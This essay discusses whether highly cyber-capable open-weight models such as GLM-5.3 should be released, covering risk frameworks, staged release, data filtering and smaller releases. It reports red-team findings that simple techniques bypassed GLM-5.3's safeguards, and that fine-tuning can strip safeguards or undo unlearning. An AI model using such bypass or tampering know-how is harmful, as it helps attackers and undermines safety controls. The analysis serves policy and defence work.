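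By 2026 the disagreement was mostly about which models should be released openly and who should decide. Amodei wants mandatory tests to identify models that are too dangerous to publish. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants the United States to develop more open models.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of developing attacks, it came behind only those two. Z.ai argued that such skills help defenders find and repair weaknesses sooner, but acknowledged that attackers could use them too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's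 president, responded within days by warning about open models this good at hacking.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working attacks by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could in April. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious people, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

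Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it benefits if customers think open models are dangerous. CAISI is more independent, and twelve days earlier it had also found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

The bypass rates matter less than the finding that anyone can now download a model with these abilities. CAISI noted of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Even if GLM-5.3 had refused every harmful request, its refusals would therefore have stopped only people who lacked the skill to alter the model and could not find an altered copy. Better safeguards would still have been useful against casual misuse.

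Fasano and colleagues also defend Anthropic's decision to limit access to Mythos Preview. They say it gave trusted defenders a head start, during which those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out more than four months after Mythos Preview. The time was useful, but many defenders had not finished when it ended. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched in November.

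Opponents of restriction would ask for better evidence than simulated attacks. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, weigh proven risks against benefits, and restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce by cheaper means. This rule protects open developers from speculative fears, and it works well for harms that people can stop once they notice them. Once weights are published, however, proof of harm may come too late to act on. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

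Hedlin, writing a few days before Anthropic's report, gives a different reason not to ban such models. He argues that if the United States stopped publishing open weights, other countries would use Chinese ones and the world would be less safe. He likens sharing better safeguards with China to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The comparison is limited because some users of an open model want to remove its safeguards, whereas a power station's operators want to prevent accidents. Methods that stop a model from acquiring a dangerous skill would therefore be more useful to share than methods that teach it to refuse harmful requests.

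### The Concordia AI and Z.ai thresholds

Z.ai itself now accepts that some models are too dangerous to publish. In its framework with Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues judge a release by what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will deploy it, and how much harm society can absorb. Whether a model is acceptable to release could therefore depend on how good defences are at the time.

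Tse and colleagues set a lower risk threshold for open models than for closed ones, so an ability that is tolerable behind an API may be too dangerous to publish. A provider can screen its API users, but published weights are available to everyone at once. Because a skilled team can strip out the safeguards and share the altered copy, Tse and colleagues want developers to test both the planned release and the most dangerous version that a well-resourced group could make by fine-tuning it.

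| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra precautions | Release in stages, or restrict access |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

The framework recommends that developers combine these factors in an overall judgement and sets no numerical threshold, so a company that wants to publish can weigh them in its own favour. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but don't discuss how easily testers got past its safeguards.

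They also recommend the most intensive testing for models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter checks for models well below it. But if closed models become extremely dangerous, a dangerous open model could be far enough below them to qualify for the lighter checks. The framework's red lines reduce this problem because they describe outcomes that are unacceptable regardless of what closed models can do.

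Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of losing control of an AI system because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. Their view is debatable, since a provider can shut down a hosted model that misbehaves, but nobody can shut down every downloaded copy.

### Delayed release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and gave selected security partners access first. It published the weights on 25 August, three days before its deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The precedent matters even though Wagner's employer later wrote its framework with Z.ai.

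Eleven days is long enough to run tests and perhaps cancel a release, but far too short to repair much of what the testers find. Delaying a release until maintainers have fixed a list of known flaws would protect more people than delaying it until a set date, though a slow maintainer could then hold up the release for months.

Z.ai also planned to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. A company can enforce that on its own service, but it can't check who is running a downloaded copy. If the published weights contain the same abilities, the restriction applies only to the hosted version. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep requiring customers to register for their most cyber-capable models as long as they keep the weights private.

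### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, and a few steps of fine-tuning can often make it accessible again. If the material was removed before training, someone who wants the model to know it has to find it and teach it to the model.

Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences available, partly because of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). For that study, researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text much better than models with other safeguards, and filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks. But they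 could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and a model connected to a search tool could find such information itself.

A new model can be more dangerous than the one it replaces even when filtering works. Suppose a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its new one would score 90% without filtering and 80% with it. Filtering then prevents a sixth of the increase (10 of 60 percentage points). The filtered model fails twice as many tasks as it would without filtering (20% instead of 10%), but it is still much better at hacking than the previous model.

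Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and repairing programs, which many customers want from the model. A developer that removed enough material to make a large model a poor hacker might also make it a poor programmer and less useful to defenders. Knowledge about making a particular pathogen is more specialised, so a developer can remove it with less effect on other users.

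Methods applied after training have been less durable. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated the best techniques for making it "unlearn" a subject. *Media Monitor* mentions a recent finding that no current method withstands every kind of tampering. In another approach, developers put dangerous skills into a separate part of the model that they can leave out of the published version, but they have shown this only on a small scale.

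Developers of open models have little commercial reason to pay for such work, because customers rarely choose a model because of what it cannot do. Hedlin proposes that the American government promise to pay for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery, and Hedlin thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars. The programme would help only if the safety standard covered what people can do with a model after altering it.

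### Releasing smaller models

A developer can keep its largest model closed and publish a smaller one, as Alibaba has promised to do with Qwen4. Small models provide much of the privacy and continuity that people want from open weights, and more people can run them. The developer gives up less revenue than it would by publishing its largest model. Researchers can study the smaller model, but they will miss any flaw or ability that appears only in the larger one.

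Size is an unreliable measure of danger, however. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, but was better at hacking. Models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card have also matched frontier performance within a year, so a fixed size limit would soon allow the release of models with the abilities it was meant to keep private. A limit based on tests of a model's abilities avoids this problem, but developers have to repeat the tests for every release, including small models.
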